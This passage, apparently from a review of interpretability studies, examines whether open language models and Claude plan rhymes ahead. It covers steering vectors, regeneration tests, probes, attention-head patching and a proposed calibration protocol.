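The broadest evidence on rhyme planning comes from open models, including some from a text-only test that would also work on Claude. Maar and colleagues, who presented their work at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026, wanted to know whether Anthropic's finding held beyond a handful of examples from one closed model. They also wanted cheaper tools. On Manifund, a site where researchers raise money for projects, Maar gave the computing cost as $600 to $800. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, a co-author, commented there that the work wouldn't be groundbreaking, but that it was useful to check a result from very elaborate methods with very simple ones.

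Maar and colleagues tested twelve models, with between one and 32 billion parameters, from the Gemma2, Gemma3, Qwen3 and Llama 3 families. The total is 23 because they tested eleven of them in two versions: a base version, trained only to predict text, and an instruction-tuned version, trained further to follow requests. The twelfth, Qwen3 32B, has no public base version.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote most of the first lines, 105 for each of ten rhyme families: -ing, -air, -ip, -oat, -ird, -ee, -ight, -ake, -ow and -it. The team used 85 lines from each family to compute the steering and the other 20 to test it. They then formed 20 ordered pairs of families, such as -ing to -air, so that each family was the starting sound twice and the target twice.

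For each test line, every model wrote a second line 50 times. That gives 1,000 couplets per family without steering and 1,000 per pair with steering, or about 30,000 per model. But the 50 continuations of a line are not independent of each other, and each family had only 20 test lines.

### The steering vector

To steer a model from -ing to -ight, the researchers recorded its activations at one layer and one position, such as the last word, for all the training lines that end in -ight. They averaged these, did the same for the -ing lines, and subtracted the second average from the first. The subject and wording of individual lines mostly cancel out, which leaves what lines with one sound have in common and lines with the other lack. For a starting family $A$ and a target family $B$, the steering vector is

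$$v_{A \to B} = 1.5\left(\frac{1}{|T_B|}\sum_{p \in T_B} h_{\ell,i}(p) \;-\; \frac{1}{|T_A|}\sum_{p \in T_A} h_{\ell,i}(p)\right)$$

where $T_A$ and $T_B$ are the two sets of training lines and $h_{\ell,i}(p)$ is the list of activations at layer $\ell$ and position $i$ when the model reads line $p$. The researchers added $v_{A \to B}$ to the activations at a single token and let the model write the second line as usual. The first line in the prompt still ended on the old sound.

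Multiplying the steering vector by 1 often works, but Maar and colleagues found that 1.5 or 2 had a more consistent effect, probably because the extra length makes up for an imprecise estimate. The formula in their paper has sums where the text describes averages. With 85 lines on each side, sums would make the vector 85 times too long. Ma and Rui used averages when they repeated the steering.

The averages work better if no single word dominates a rhyme family. If most of the -ight lines ended in "night", the vector would partly represent night-time. The team therefore replaced the most lopsided sets with new ones, in which 17 words each ended five lines. Balancing a set can't remove all the meaning, though, because "light", "bright" and "night" are related in subject as well as sound.

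In most models, steered lines ended on the new sound about as often as unsteered lines ended on the original one. For example, after "Whispers of freedom found in a bird's wing", Gemma2 9B wrote "Soaring above where true joy will sing" without steering and "Soaring above bathed in a golden light" when steered towards -ight. Steering clearly worked less well in the base versions of Gemma3 1B and Llama 3.2 3B, which were also the worst at rhyming without it.

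Maar and colleagues take this as evidence of forward planning. They argue that if a position held no plan for a later word, changing that position would not predictably change the later word. I don't think this follows when the position is the last word of the first line.

An improviser also has to look back at "wing" when it reaches the end of its own line. If steering has made the activations at "wing" resemble those of a word ending in -ight, the improviser will pick up that sound and write "light". The researchers did check whether steering just swaps one final token for another. That is unlikely, because most of their rhyme words are single tokens and words in the same rhyme family usually don't share their last token. But steering could still be swapping the sound itself, so to show planning it has to change the words before the rhyme too.

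Jacopin raises a different objection, about comparing models. The unscaled steering vector has a length of 4.0 in a one-billion-parameter Llama model and 116.1 in a two-billion-parameter Gemma model, so the same multiplier may steer one model weakly and another strongly. This is a good reason not to rank models by how well they respond to steering. But activations also differ in size between models, so the raw lengths probably exaggerate the problem. Jacopin's replication is small and steers each model at a fixed layer, about four fifths of the way through. Maar and colleagues searched all the layers for the best one, which was typically an early layer when they steered at the last word.

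### Regenerating the last word

The regeneration test asks whether the words before the rhyme lead to it. Here it is with a couplet by Gemma2 9B:

1. The model reads "The house was built with sturdy, reddish brick" and writes "And stood for years, enduring every trick".
2. The researcher deletes the first line, so that nothing in the text shows what the second line has to rhyme with.
3. The researcher also deletes "trick", which leaves "And stood for years, enduring every".
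4. The model reads this fragment and supplies a new last word.
5. Any word in the -ick family counts as a success, whether or not it is "trick".

Most readers would probably finish the fragment with "storm". It makes little sense for a house to endure a trick, and the line reads as if the model had chosen its rhyme late. Gemma2 9B wrote other second lines for the same house that end in "a steadfast trick" and "a testament to stick", which are no better. But when the first line ended in "weep", the same model wrote "For unspoken sorrows, secrets they gently keep", where "secrets they gently" leads straight to "keep". A single couplet can look planned or unplanned, so the test is only meaningful as an average over many.

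It also needs a baseline, because models end lines in "night" and "light" fairly often whatever came before. Let $R_{ab}$ be the share of fragments from lines written to rhyme with family $a$ that the model completes with a word from family $b$. With ten families, the regeneration rate and the chance level are

$$\text{rate} = \frac{1}{10}\sum_a R_{aa}, \qquad \text{chance} = \frac{1}{90}\sum_{a \ne b} R_{ab}$$

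The chance level is how often the model supplies a word from one of the wrong families. If the fragments contained no trace of the rhyme, family $b$ would appear with the same probability $p_b$ after every kind of line, and the rate and the chance level would both equal the average of the $p_b$. A family that is common after every kind of line therefore raises both equally and can't produce a gap between them.

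All 23 models scored above chance. Larger models generally scored higher than smaller ones, and instruction-tuned models higher than their base versions.

An improviser could still beat this baseline in two ways. The subject of the poem might lead to the rhyme, since a line about bedtime would probably end in "night" anyway. The improviser could also choose where to stop. Suppose it is writing "The baby slept all night long" without any thought of rhyme. It can stop at "night" if the first line ended in "light", or go on to "long" if the first line ended in "song". The fragments "The baby slept all" and "The baby slept all night" then lead to "night" and "long", and both count as successes, even though the rhyme affected only where the line ended. Metre limits this freedom, because the two lines of a couplet should be about the same length, but the chance level doesn't correct for the choice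 of stopping point.

Steering helps with the first problem. A steered line follows the same first line as an unsteered one, so the subject of the first line favours the old rhyme family if it favours any. Maar and colleagues removed the last word of the steered lines and had the models regenerate it. The new words came from the target family nearly as often as words regenerated from unsteered lines came from the original family. In Gemma3 27B, the two rates were also close for individual families. The subject of the first line can't explain this result. Subject could play a part only if the steering vector changes it too, for example if the -ight vector makes a model write about lamps and stars as well as rhyme.

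### Running the regeneration test on Claude

Without steering, the test requires no access to the model's internals. A researcher collects Claude's couplets, deletes the first line and the last word of each, and sends the rest back through the API for Claude to complete in a new conversation, where it can't see the deleted text. The researcher estimates the chance level from the same completions.

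The main difficulty is getting a chat model to continue a fragment instead of commenting on it. Haiku 4.5 accepts prefill, so the fragment can be the start of its reply. For newer models, the prompt has to ask for the missing word without mentioning poems or rhyme. A researcher could also give Claude's fragments to an open base model, which continues text. If that model also recovers the rhyme family, the clue must be in the words themselves, not in a habit peculiar to Claude.

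A score above chance would be weak evidence for Anthropic's account, because even the weakest of the 23 open models achieved one. Claude very probably would too, so a score at chance would be much more surprising. A score above chance also wouldn't show whether Claude had planned "rabbit" or only a line that could easily end on that sound.

### How early in the line the rhyme matters

Maar and colleagues also measured how steering changes the words in the middle of the line. They fed each unsteered couplet back through the model twice, once with steering and once without, and compared the two sets of next-token probabilities at every position in the second line. They counted how often the most likely token changed, and how often the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence exceeded 1:

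$$D = \sum_w P(w)\,\log\frac{P(w)}{Q(w)}$$

Here $P$ gives the probabilities without steering and $Q$ gives the probabilities with it. The divergence is zero if the two are identical and grows as they differ more.

Both runs read exactly the same words, so a difference in the middle of the line can't come from where the line stops. A researcher can try to make the same comparison from outside by prefilling the same opening and changing the rhyme, but that changes the first line's wording, which steering leaves alone.

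In an example from Gemma3 27B, steering from -ee to -ight changed the most likely next word after the first word, "Now", from "it" to "all", although the divergence was still below 1. At a comma later in the line, the most likely next word changed again and the divergence passed the threshold.

Larger and instruction-tuned models generally showed more of these changes, but how early the first one came varied much less with size. The base versions of Gemma2 had unusually high divergences without higher scores on the other measures, so the threshold of 1 may not mean the same thing in every model. Both measures also count any change in the probabilities, including changes that don't help the new rhyme.

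Maar and colleagues suggest that instruction tuning may strengthen planning, but it may just make models rhyme more often. All the measures rise with how often a model rhymes, and a base model is more likely to follow the heading "A rhyming couplet:" with a line that doesn't rhyme. Such lines will score badly on every measure, whether or not the model can plan. When the researchers kept only the cases where models rhymed reliably, the measures agreed much less. An early effect of the rhyme didn't necessarily lead to better rhymes, and sometimes a model produced a suitable rhyme word before the line would naturally end.

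### The newline and two attention heads

Steering at the last word of the first line worked in every model. Steering at the newline had a pronounced effect only in Gemma2 9B and Gemma3 27B, in both their base and instruction-tuned versions. Size alone doesn't explain this, because Qwen3 32B is larger than either.

Ma and Rui found the same pattern with their own lines, 100 for each of ten rhyme sounds. In Gemma-3-27B, steering at the last word stopped working at around layer 30. Steering at the newline became effective at about the same depth and produced the target rhyme in 85% to 95% of lines. By that point the model has apparently copied the rhyme sound to the newline, so changing the last word no longer affects the rhyme. In Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B, steering at the newline had no measurable effect at any layer.

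Maar and colleagues also looked at individual features using sparse autoencoders, which split activations into interpretable parts much as Anthropic's transcoder does. One feature in Gemma2 9B is active on words that rhyme with "night". It also tends to be active on the newline after the first line of an -ight couplet, but not on the newline after the second, when the rhyme is complete. A similar feature in Llama 3.1 8B is active on the rhyming words but not on the newline.

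The Gemma feature also controls the rhyme. The researchers subtracted a feature for -eep words from it and added the result at the newline after a line ending in "weep". Gemma2 9B then ended the next line on an -ight word in 832 of 1,000 attempts, such as "the lonely, darkest night". So the newline result in this model doesn't depend on averaging activations.

To find out how the sound gets from the first line into the second, the team steered the instruction-tuned Gemma2 9B at the newline and identified two attention heads, separate units within an attention layer, that read the steering vector. The researchers recorded these heads' outputs under steering, then ran the model without steering and patched in only those outputs.

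They measured the effect in logits, the scores that a model converts into probabilities. A token whose logit is higher than another's by $d$ is $e^d$ times as likely. In the table, a positive number means that the first token of the steered continuation is the more likely one.

| First line ends in | Unsteered continuation | Steered continuation | No steering | Two heads patched | Full steering | Effect recovered |
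|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "brick" | "every trick" | "sun and rain" | −2.6 | 4.6 | 5.5 | 89% |
| "pain" | "in vain" | "quite sick" | −3.4 | 1.5 | 4.8 | 59% |
| "wing" | "where true joy will sing" | "bathed in golden light" | −14.5 | 2.1 | 3.4 | 93% |
| "height" | "day and the night" | "the ages they sing" | −4.9 | −1.1 | 0.9 | 66% |

After "And stood for years, enduring", the unsteered model assigns "every" about 13 times the probability of "sun". With full steering, "sun" becomes about 240 times as likely as "every", and with only the two heads patched, about 100 times. "Sun" becomes likely because it leads to "rain" two words later, and doesn't itself rhyme with anything here. This is some of the clearest evidence in the study that a rhyme shapes the words before it.

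In the couplet about mountains, whose first line ends in "height", the two heads recovered 66% of the effect, but the model's original continuation was still more likely. The researchers tested only four couplets, at positions where steering already had a large effect, so the percentages don't show how much these heads matter in an average line. The heads attend to both the last word and the newline, and Gemma3 27B could still plan well when the researchers blocked attention to only one of them, so even in these models the newline is not the only place that carries the rhyme.

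### "Light" or "night"

These experiments all concern rhyme families. A model steered from -ing to -ight can end the line on "light", "night" or "bright", and the researchers count each as a success. Anthropic, however, claims that Claude had particular words in mind, "rabbit" and "habit".

Maar and colleagues tried several times to steer towards a single word and describe one attempt in detail. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote 20 couplets ending in "light" and 20 ending in "night", with first lines that strongly suggested the word. The researchers kept only the first lines for which the model chose the right word at least 80% of the time, which left a handful for each word. They used these lines to compute a steering vector at the newline, then tested it with 500 samples on one new line, "The forest path seemed to shrink quite tight".

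The vector changed the probability of the chosen word by at most 20 percentage points in Gemma2 9B and 50 in Gemma3 27B. With 500 samples, neither figure is just noise, but the vector could have encoded a subject as well as a word. Lines that strongly suggest "light" are likely to be about lamps or dawn, and lines that suggest "night" are likely to be about darkness. So the shifts are an uncertain measure of word planning, even in this one poem.

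Gemma2 9B may still have a word-level plan despite the small effect. The team steered only at the newline, and a vector from so few lines may be imprecise. But in the rhyme-family experiments, a few examples were enough to steer the most capable models, so the shortage of lines may not be the main reason for the small effect.

Claude 3.5 Haiku, by contrast, ended most of its lines on the particular word that Anthropic injected. Maar and colleagues suggest that planning for specific words may emerge as models get larger. This is plausible, but the evidence is two Gemma models from different generations and a comparison with Claude, which was tested with a different method. Anthropic injected features that already stood for particular words, while Maar and colleagues had to extract a word from the difference between a few poems, so the methods may explain part of the gap. Maar's original plan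 on Manifund was to run the full set of experiments on specific words as well as rhyme families, which would have been a much better test.

### Whether implicit planning is universal

Maar and colleagues conclude that implicit planning is "a universal mechanism", present in models from one billion parameters upwards. Their measures bear on different parts of the claim about Claude:

| Result | What it supports | What it leaves open |
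|---|---|---|
| Steering at the last word changes the rhyme, in all models | The sound claim, weakly | An improviser that looks back at the first line would respond too |
| Regeneration beats chance, in all models | The shaping claim, for a sound | The subject of the poem and the choice of where to stop |
| Steered lines regenerate the new family, in most models at close to the normal rate | The sound claim, and the shaping claim for a sound | Whether the vector also carries a subject, and where the line stops |
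| Steering changes word probabilities in the middle of the line | The shaping claim, for a sound | Whether each change helps the new rhyme |
| Steering at the newline changes the rhyme, in Gemma2 9B and Gemma3 27B | The newline claim, for those two | The last word carries the rhyme as well |
| Steering favours "light" or "night", in the same two models | The word claim, more in Gemma3 27B than in Gemma2 9B | One test line, and vectors that may carry a subject |

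The shaping claim about Claude is that a planned word, "rabbit", influenced the choice of "like". The open-model results show only that a required sound can influence earlier words. This weaker result still counts as planning under the looser definition that Maar and colleagues use. Nainani, Watts and colleagues conclude that planning is not universal, but they use a stricter definition, so the two conclusions conflict less than they seem to.

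The word "mechanism" is harder to defend than "universal". In all the models, something at the end of one line affects the words of the next, but they seem to do this in different ways. The newline matters in only some models. Maar and colleagues also steered answers to questions, where the planned noun affected the choice between "a" and "an", but the two heads that carry rhymes in Gemma2 9B contributed little there.

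They may also differ greatly in how much they plan. In the Qwen-3 circuit that Hanna and Ameisen traced, the rhyme matters mainly near the end of the line. A model like that could still beat chance in the regeneration test, because preparing the last two or three words is enough to make the rhyme easier to guess. The test doesn't distinguish between choosing a suitable adjective before "rabbit" and building the whole line around the word.

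## Circuit and patching studies that find less planning

Hanna and Ameisen traced how Qwen-3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters produce a rhyme and found little sign of preparation before the last few words of a line.

The study isn't independent of Anthropic. Emmanuel Ameisen works there and also co-authored the study of Claude 3.5 Haiku, and Michael Hanna did the work in Anthropic's fellowship programme. But the models and code are public, so anyone with the hardware can repeat it.

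### Fetching the rhyme late in the line

Qwen-3 32B wrote the first lines, on 43 topics such as war, friendship and the weather, and 985 were left after the researchers removed the badly formed ones. The lines were new, so no model could complete them from memory. Each model wrote its most likely second line. After "Two hearts entwined where vows take root", the 14B model wrote "A love that grows in tender fruit", and the 8B model wrote "A love that time cannot undo", which matches only the vowel. The 14B model rhymed exactly in about 60% of couplets.

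For each model, Hanna and Ameisen took up to 100 couplets that rhymed and traced the causes of the rhyme word. They used attribution graphs, as Anthropic did for Claude, but with a separate transcoder for each MLP layer. In the larger models, most of the graphs had the same structure. For example, after "Fury burns where calm once stayed", Qwen-3 14B wrote "Hope flickers where the shadows laid" as follows:

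1. At "stayed", features for the end of a line of poetry are active, along with features for the sound "-ayed".
2. The model starts the second line with little planning.
3. About halfway through, features for an approaching line end become active. They make the model attend to the end of the first line.
4. Attention copies the "-ayed" features into the second line, where they stay active until the model writes "laid".
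5. Features for the end of a line then make the model stop.

Several features usually represent "-ayed", some for the vowel and others for the final "d". The model therefore copies a sound, and "laid" is only one of the words that fit it.

The graphs can't show why the model attends to "stayed", so the researchers tested that step by changing the features. When they set the end-of-line features at the end of the first line to minus five times their normal value, every model above 0.6B rhymed in fewer than 20% of couplets. The models had rhymed all of these couplets without the change. The lines stayed fluent, so the intervention hadn't simply broken the models.

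Reversing the features for an approaching line end had a similar effect. Boosting them near the start of the second line made the models rhyme more than two tokens early, and sometimes several times in a row, as in "Beneath the gray lay stray". These results are good evidence that a signal about the line's length triggers the search for a rhyme.

### New wording that doesn't prepare for the new rhyme

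The sound features at the end of the first line could still be a plan if they also shape the second line. To test this, Hanna and Ameisen suppressed them and boosted the features from a couplet with a different rhyme. The 8B and 14B models then ended the second line on the new sound about 40% of the time, or up to 60% when counting a matching vowel alone as a success.

Hanna and Ameisen count this as forward planning, but an improviser that looks back at the first line would respond in the same way.

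Steering also changed the words before the rhyme. In the 8B and 14B models, steered lines departed from the original wording earlier than lines sampled at temperature 1. In the 0.6B and 1.7B models, steering made no more difference than random sampling.

The researchers then tested whether the new words led to the new rhyme. They deleted the last word from the steered and unsteered versions of each second line, kept the first line in the prompt, and had the model supply the missing word while they steered it towards the new rhyme. If the steered wording had prepared for the new rhyme, the model should have produced that rhyme more often after it. The model produced it about equally often after both versions.

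Without steering, the original wording led to the original rhyme nearly 100% of the time, and the steered wording did so about 60% of the time. This gap could come from how the researchers selected couplets, rather than from the original wording setting up the rhyme. They used only couplets that the model had already rhymed, so giving it back its own words would reproduce the rhyme. The steered wording was not selected this way, and 60% is about how often the 14B model rhymes anyway.

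Hanna and Ameisen conclude that backward planning is not strong in these models, although the results for the 8B and 14B models slightly favor it. Their rule for finding rhyme features misses some of them, so the steering may have changed only part of the model's representation of the sound.

### Features for a particular word

In a small minority of Qwen-3 14B's couplets, the circuit contained a feature for saying a specific word, and this feature was active before the model wrote the word. For example, a feature for saying "night" was active before the model wrote "in the night". These "say X" features are the study's closest match to Claude's "rabbit" features.

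To test whether such features make a model prepare for the word, the researchers boosted the features while models continued fragments of simple children's stories. One continuation changed from "She saw a cat and started to follow it" to "She saw a cat in the night". Boosting a feature for "dream" produced phrases like "a recurring dream". In both cases, the model wrote words that suited the ending.

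This didn't happen often. Even in Qwen-3 14B, only about 10% of the continuations contained the word, made sense, and had wording adapted to it. The results also depended on how strongly the researchers boosted the feature.

The known effect on Claude's wording doesn't extend much further back. "Like" comes three words before "rabbit", and "in" two words before "night". The timing differs more, because Claude's "rabbit" features were active at the newline, before the line had begun.

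Hanna and Ameisen suggest that models learn to plan only after they have exhausted easier ways to improve their predictions. Ordinary pretraining may also do little to encourage planning, because the model always continues from a human author's words, which set up the rhyme well even when the model would not have. A model trained by reinforcement learning on its own output has to continue from its own mistakes, which may encourage planning. If this is right, a model's training could matter as much as its size, but Hanna and Ameisen didn't test this.

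### Rhyme information at the newline

Ma and Rui tested fourteen models of up to 70 billion parameters from the Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3 families. They examined where the rhyme information is in each model and whether the model uses it there.

They began with probes. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 1,200 couplets, and each model wrote its own second line for each one. For every layer and several token positions, the researchers trained a linear probe on 1,000 couplets to predict the rhyme word from the activations $h$:

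$$\hat p = \operatorname{softmax}(Wh + b)$$

They tested it on the other 200. The rhyme word came about eight tokens after the newline on average. In ordinary prose, probes trying to predict a token eight places ahead did no better than guessing from word frequency, but probes at the newline in couplets did far better.

Probes at the newline also did better than probes at the first word of the second line, by a margin that grew with model size. In Gemma-3, the largest gap at any layer rose from 11 percentage points at 1B to 38 at 27B. The largest Qwen3 and Llama-3 models also had clear gaps, but the researchers couldn't distinguish the gaps from zero in models up to 8B in those families.

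A probe can score well here without finding a plan for a word. If the activations at the newline encode only the sound of "fright", a probe trained on many couplets can learn that this sound often leads to "night". The information about which word is likely would then be in the probe, not in the model's activations.

To find out whether the models use the information, Ma and Rui turned to activation patching, which replaces an internal state with the state from a run on another prompt. One pair of prompts used these first lines:

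- "She felt a sudden sense of fright"
- "She felt a sudden sense of fear"

Both prompts continued with "and hoped that", so the model only had to finish the second line. When the activations from "fear" were patched into the "fright" prompt, one completion was "and hoped that someone would appear". The other pairs also used words with related meanings, such as "grief" and "pain", so a change of subject is unlikely to explain a change of rhyme.

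In Gemma-3-27B, patching the newline at the best single layer produced the new rhyme in 63% of lines, with a 95% interval of 48% to 78%. In the other models, no single layer had a clear effect. The researchers also patched every layer at once. These are the results for the smallest and largest models in each family, plus the second-largest Gemma:

| Model | New rhyme after patching the last word | New rhyme after patching the newline |
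|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 0.6B | 1% | 7% |
| Qwen3 32B | 76% | 1% |
| Gemma-3 1B | 37% | 1% |
| Gemma-3 12B | 90% | 0% |
| Gemma-3 27B | 85% | 67% |
| Llama-3 1B | 59% | 2% |
| Llama-3 70B | 75% | 2% |

The experiment used only five prompt pairs, with 20 samples for each. At the best layer, the rate for individual pairs ranged from 40% to 90%. An interval based on resampling five pairs is likely to be too narrow. But 67% is so far above the other models' rates that a few more pairs would probably not remove the difference, and the same contrast appeared when Ma and Rui steered the models with a larger set of lines.

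Tokenisation doesn't explain the difference either. Qwen3 and Llama-3 combine the comma and line break into one token, while Gemma-3 keeps them separate. But the smaller Gemma-3 models also keep them separate, and patching their newline did nothing.

Jacopin found that the newline had equally little effect on the rhyme in four open models with 0.6 to 2.6 billion parameters. He replaced the entire newline state, at every layer, with the state from a poem with a different rhyme. This changed the rhyme in 11 of 1,260 lines, compared with 4 without patching. He also injected a feature for a particular word at the newline. The models wrote that word as the first word of the line in 703 of 720 samples, and the rhyme at the end didn't change. Claude, by contrast, wrote an injected "green" at the end of the line. The tests aren't equivalent, because Jacopin selected features that promote a word as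 output. He describes his result as a boundary condition on Anthropic's finding, not a refutation.

### Five attention heads in Gemma-3-27B

Ma and Rui then looked for the components that carry information about the rhyme to the newline token in Gemma-3-27B. They ranked attention heads by how much each attends from the newline to the last word of the first line. Patching the top one, two or three heads had almost no effect, but patching the top five produced the new rhyme in 46% of lines.

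That test replaced everything the heads wrote at the newline, including information from elsewhere in the prompt. A stricter test isolated the route from the last word:

1. The model reads the "fright" prompt, with only the activations at the last word replaced by those for "fear".
2. The researchers save what the five heads write at the newline.
3. The model reads the unchanged "fright" prompt, and the researchers insert only those saved outputs.

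This produced the new rhyme in 57% of lines, about 90% of the effect of replacing the whole newline state. MLP layers at the newline and random sets of heads had no effect. The 90% is imprecise because there were so few prompt pairs, and adding more heads reduced the effect. Still, the five heads appear to carry most of the rhyme information that Gemma-3-27B uses at the newline.

### Why a model may not use what a probe can read

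An attention head passes information to a later position $j$ by adding up contributions from earlier positions:

$$o_j = \sum_{i \le j} \alpha_{ji}\, W h_i$$

Here $h_i$ is the list of activations at position $i$, $\alpha_{ji}$ is how much the head attends to that position, and $W$ selects which information the head copies. A probe can read the rhyme from the newline whenever some direction in $h_i$ contains it. But that information can reach the rhyme word only if later heads attend to the newline and copy that direction. If none do, changing that direction at the newline does not affect the rhyme.

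Ma and Rui suggest that the information may be only a by-product of attending to "fright". Larger models may simply copy more of that information.

Hanna and Ameisen found a similar gap in prose. They asked models to add a sentence to a story and introduce a new animal, then trained probes to predict the animal from the prompt's last token. In Llama-3 8B, the probes did fairly well. The researchers then replaced that token's activations, at every layer, with those from a prompt that had led to a different animal. In every model they tested, the different animal appeared less than 10% of the time, and the original usually stayed. The sentences also contained few clues about the animal; "small, curious", for example, fits a mouse as well as a fox.

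A model may still use a position even if patching it doesn't change the rhyme, though. The patched newline contains the new sound, but the last word still contains the old one, and a model that uses both might rhyme with the last word. This probably doesn't hide a large effect of the newline in Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B. Replacing the last word's activations changed the rhyme even at late layers, where the newline already contained the old sound. If the newline had much influence, the old rhyme should have persisted.

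### How this fits with planning from one billion parameters

Maar and colleagues report planning in all 23 models they tested, including Qwen3 models. Much of the apparent disagreement comes from what each study counted as planning and what the model could read when it supplied the last word:

| Study | What the test requires | What the model can read | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maar and colleagues, regeneration | The words before the rhyme lead to its rhyme family more often than chance | Only the second line | All models pass |
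| Hanna and Ameisen, steered wording | Steered words make the new rhyme likelier than the original words do | Both lines, with steering still on | Little or no effect in Qwen-3 |
| Nainani and Watts | A feature for the exact later word changes the next word and later ones, and removing it removes the word | Both lines | Gemma-2-2B fails on the carrot couplet |
| Ma and Rui, patching | Replacing the newline state changes the rhyme sound | Both lines, with the second line's opening supplied | Only Gemma-3-27B passes |

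The regeneration test can detect preparation as slight as a suitable final adjective. Hanna and Ameisen's test measures whether the wording helps when the model can also get the sound directly from the first line. Weak preparation could therefore show up in the regeneration test but not in theirs.

Better wording may have had little room to help, even though steering produced the new rhyme only about 40% of the time. Steering might work completely in 40% of couplets and fail completely in the rest. Wording then couldn't help in any of them, because the model would either already produce the new rhyme or not have the new sound.

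The difference between a sound and a word matters most in Nainani and Watts's study. Gemma-2-2B completed the carrot couplet with "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit". They found features for sounds such as "et", and others for compulsion, as in "had to grab". Features for "habit" affected the output only at the last step. The model seems to have combined a sound with the idea of compulsion at the point where the line needed a noun. It might still count as a planner under Maar and colleagues' looser definition if the sound had also affected earlier words.

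The rest of the disagreement about the newline comes from the choice of models, because the open-model studies found a clear effect there only in Gemma2 9B and Gemma3 27B. The Qwen3 results also agree with Hanna and Ameisen's circuit, which gets the rhyme from the last word. Nobody has explained why Gemma3 27B uses the newline and a 70-billion-parameter Llama model doesn't.

The results for steered Qwen-3 lines are harder to reconcile. Maar and colleagues found that steered lines lead to the new rhyme family nearly as often as normal lines lead to the original one. Hanna and Ameisen found that steered wording gives the new rhyme no advantage. The presence of the first line or the steering method may explain the difference. Maar and colleagues added the average difference between two sets of lines, which can include subject matter, while Hanna and Ameisen changed selected sound features. Hanna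 and Ameisen also prompted a chat model for the next line, while Maar and colleagues had each model continue the text of a poem.

Running both tests on the same steered lines would check this directly, but neither paper reports doing so. If Hanna and Ameisen's lines led to the new rhyme once the first line was removed, the two studies would have measured the same weak preparation under different conditions. If they didn't, the steering methods would be the more likely cause of the different results.

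### What a tester of Claude should expect

Models that rhyme competently can store and use the rhyme differently. Gemma-3-27B moves the rhyme sound to the newline, Llama-3.1-70B reads it from the last word, and Qwen-3 14B retrieves it partway through the line. Measuring how often Claude rhymes won't show which of these models it resembles.

The steered Qwen-3 lines also show a weakness in comparing how second lines begin. When the required rhyme changed, the larger models changed their wording early, but the new wording didn't make the new rhyme any more likely. If Claude's openings change with the rhyme, the rhyme sound has probably affected them. To show that Claude is preparing for the rhyme, the tester also has to show that the new openings make it more likely, for instance with the regeneration test.

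A short phrase such as "in the night" can be enough to pass that test, so the tester should cut the line several words before the rhyme as well as just before it. If only the last two or three words make the right ending more likely, Claude's writing looks more like Qwen-3's local planning than like building a line around "rabbit" from the start.

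## Using open models to check the tests before applying them to Claude

Suppose Claude supplies the right rhyme family in 40% of regeneration tests, against a chance level of 10%. That score is hard to interpret without knowing what a model that improvises its rhymes would get. Researchers can calibrate the test on open models, because they can find out how those models rhyme, or change how they do it, and then give them the same test. If models that rhyme in different ways all get the same score, then Claude's score isn't evidence of how Claude rhymes.

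Nobody seems to have calibrated a test of rhyme planning like this, so the protocol below is a proposal.

### A precedent from research on explanations

The closest published work is about faithfulness, meaning whether a model's explanation of an answer reflects how it reached that answer. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics*, checked seven measures of faithfulness on models that give the same answer for different reasons. For example, two altered models should both say no when asked whether Paris is the capital of France, one because it treats Berlin as the capital and the other because it treats London as the capital. An explanation that mentions Berlin is faithful only for the first model.

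A good measure should give the faithful explanation $u_i$ a higher score than the unfaithful one $v_i$. The share of pairs $Z$ in which it does so is its diagnosticity:

$$D(F) = \frac{1}{|Z|}\sum_{(u_i,v_i)\in Z} \mathbb{1}\big[F(u_i) > F(v_i)\big]$$

All seven measures have a sensible rationale, but each often failed to beat random guessing, which would give 0.5. Tests of planning could fail in the same way.

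In their main experiments, Zaman and Srivastava altered the models by putting new facts in the prompt, so they knew what each model was supposed to reason from but hadn't traced its internal reasoning. With rhymes, a researcher can check the mechanism by patching. Zaman and Srivastava's results also suggest recording graded scores, which separated faithful from unfaithful explanations better than pass-or-fail scores did.

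*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), a thesis, notes that conclusions about faithfulness can vary across tasks and models. Similarly, a planning test that works on Gemma could fail on Claude.

### Blocking attention in Gemma-3-27B

An experiment by Maar and colleagues shows what a text-only test would have to detect. They changed Gemma-3-27B's attention mask, which determines the earlier tokens the model can read from each position. In separate runs, they blocked the last word of the first line, the newline, both, or neither.

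The model rhymed badly when both were blocked. It still rhymed and planned well when only one was blocked, but its regeneration scores were highest when it could read both.

Gemma-3-27B apparently relies on the newline when it can, but doesn't need it. That would reconcile this result with the patching result of Ma and Rui, who changed most of this model's rhymes by replacing the newline's activations. Patching puts the wrong sound at the newline, while blocking only makes the newline unavailable, so the model can use the last word instead.

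The paper describes the block as stopping all information flow from the blocked token to later positions, which could mislead anyone repeating the experiment. If that were literally true, blocking the last word would also keep its sound from reaching the newline, and the model could rhyme only by chance. The model still rhymed well, so the block probably applied only to tokens in the second line.

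The experiment also makes it more doubtful that text can reveal where a model plans its rhymes. Someone who read only the couplets would have little chance of telling which of the two positions the researchers had blocked.

### Making an improviser

A test of planning needs a control that can rhyme but can't plan. Gemma-3-27B with both positions blocked isn't suitable, because it can't rhyme either. Small models that seem to improvise also rhyme poorly. Jacopin found that in poems where the third line starts a new couplet, Gemma 2 2B rhymed in only 20% to 42% of lines and Llama 3.2 1B in at most 8%. A low planning score from either model could just reflect poor rhyming.

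A better control would let a capable model see the rhyme late:

1. Block every later position, including the newline, from reading the last word of the first line.
2. Let the model write a complete second line, without access to the rhyme sound.
3. Delete the last $k$ words of that line.
4. Remove the block and let the model finish the line.

With $k = 1$, the model has to find a rhyme when the line is almost over, so it can only improvise. With $k = 3$, it can prepare a short phrase, much as Qwen-3 14B does with "in the night". A good test should give higher scores as $k$ increases.

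The block has to include the newline because the model computes the first word of the second line there. The rest of the first line can also reveal the rhyme. For example, "Whispers of freedom found in a bird's" strongly suggests "wing". The researcher should ask the model to guess the missing words and drop any lines where it often succeeds.

These controls also provide a scale. Let $S_k$ be the regeneration score when the model sees the rhyme for the last $k$ words, and $S_{\text{full}}$ its normal score. Then

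$$f_k = \frac{S_k - S_1}{S_{\text{full}} - S_1}$$

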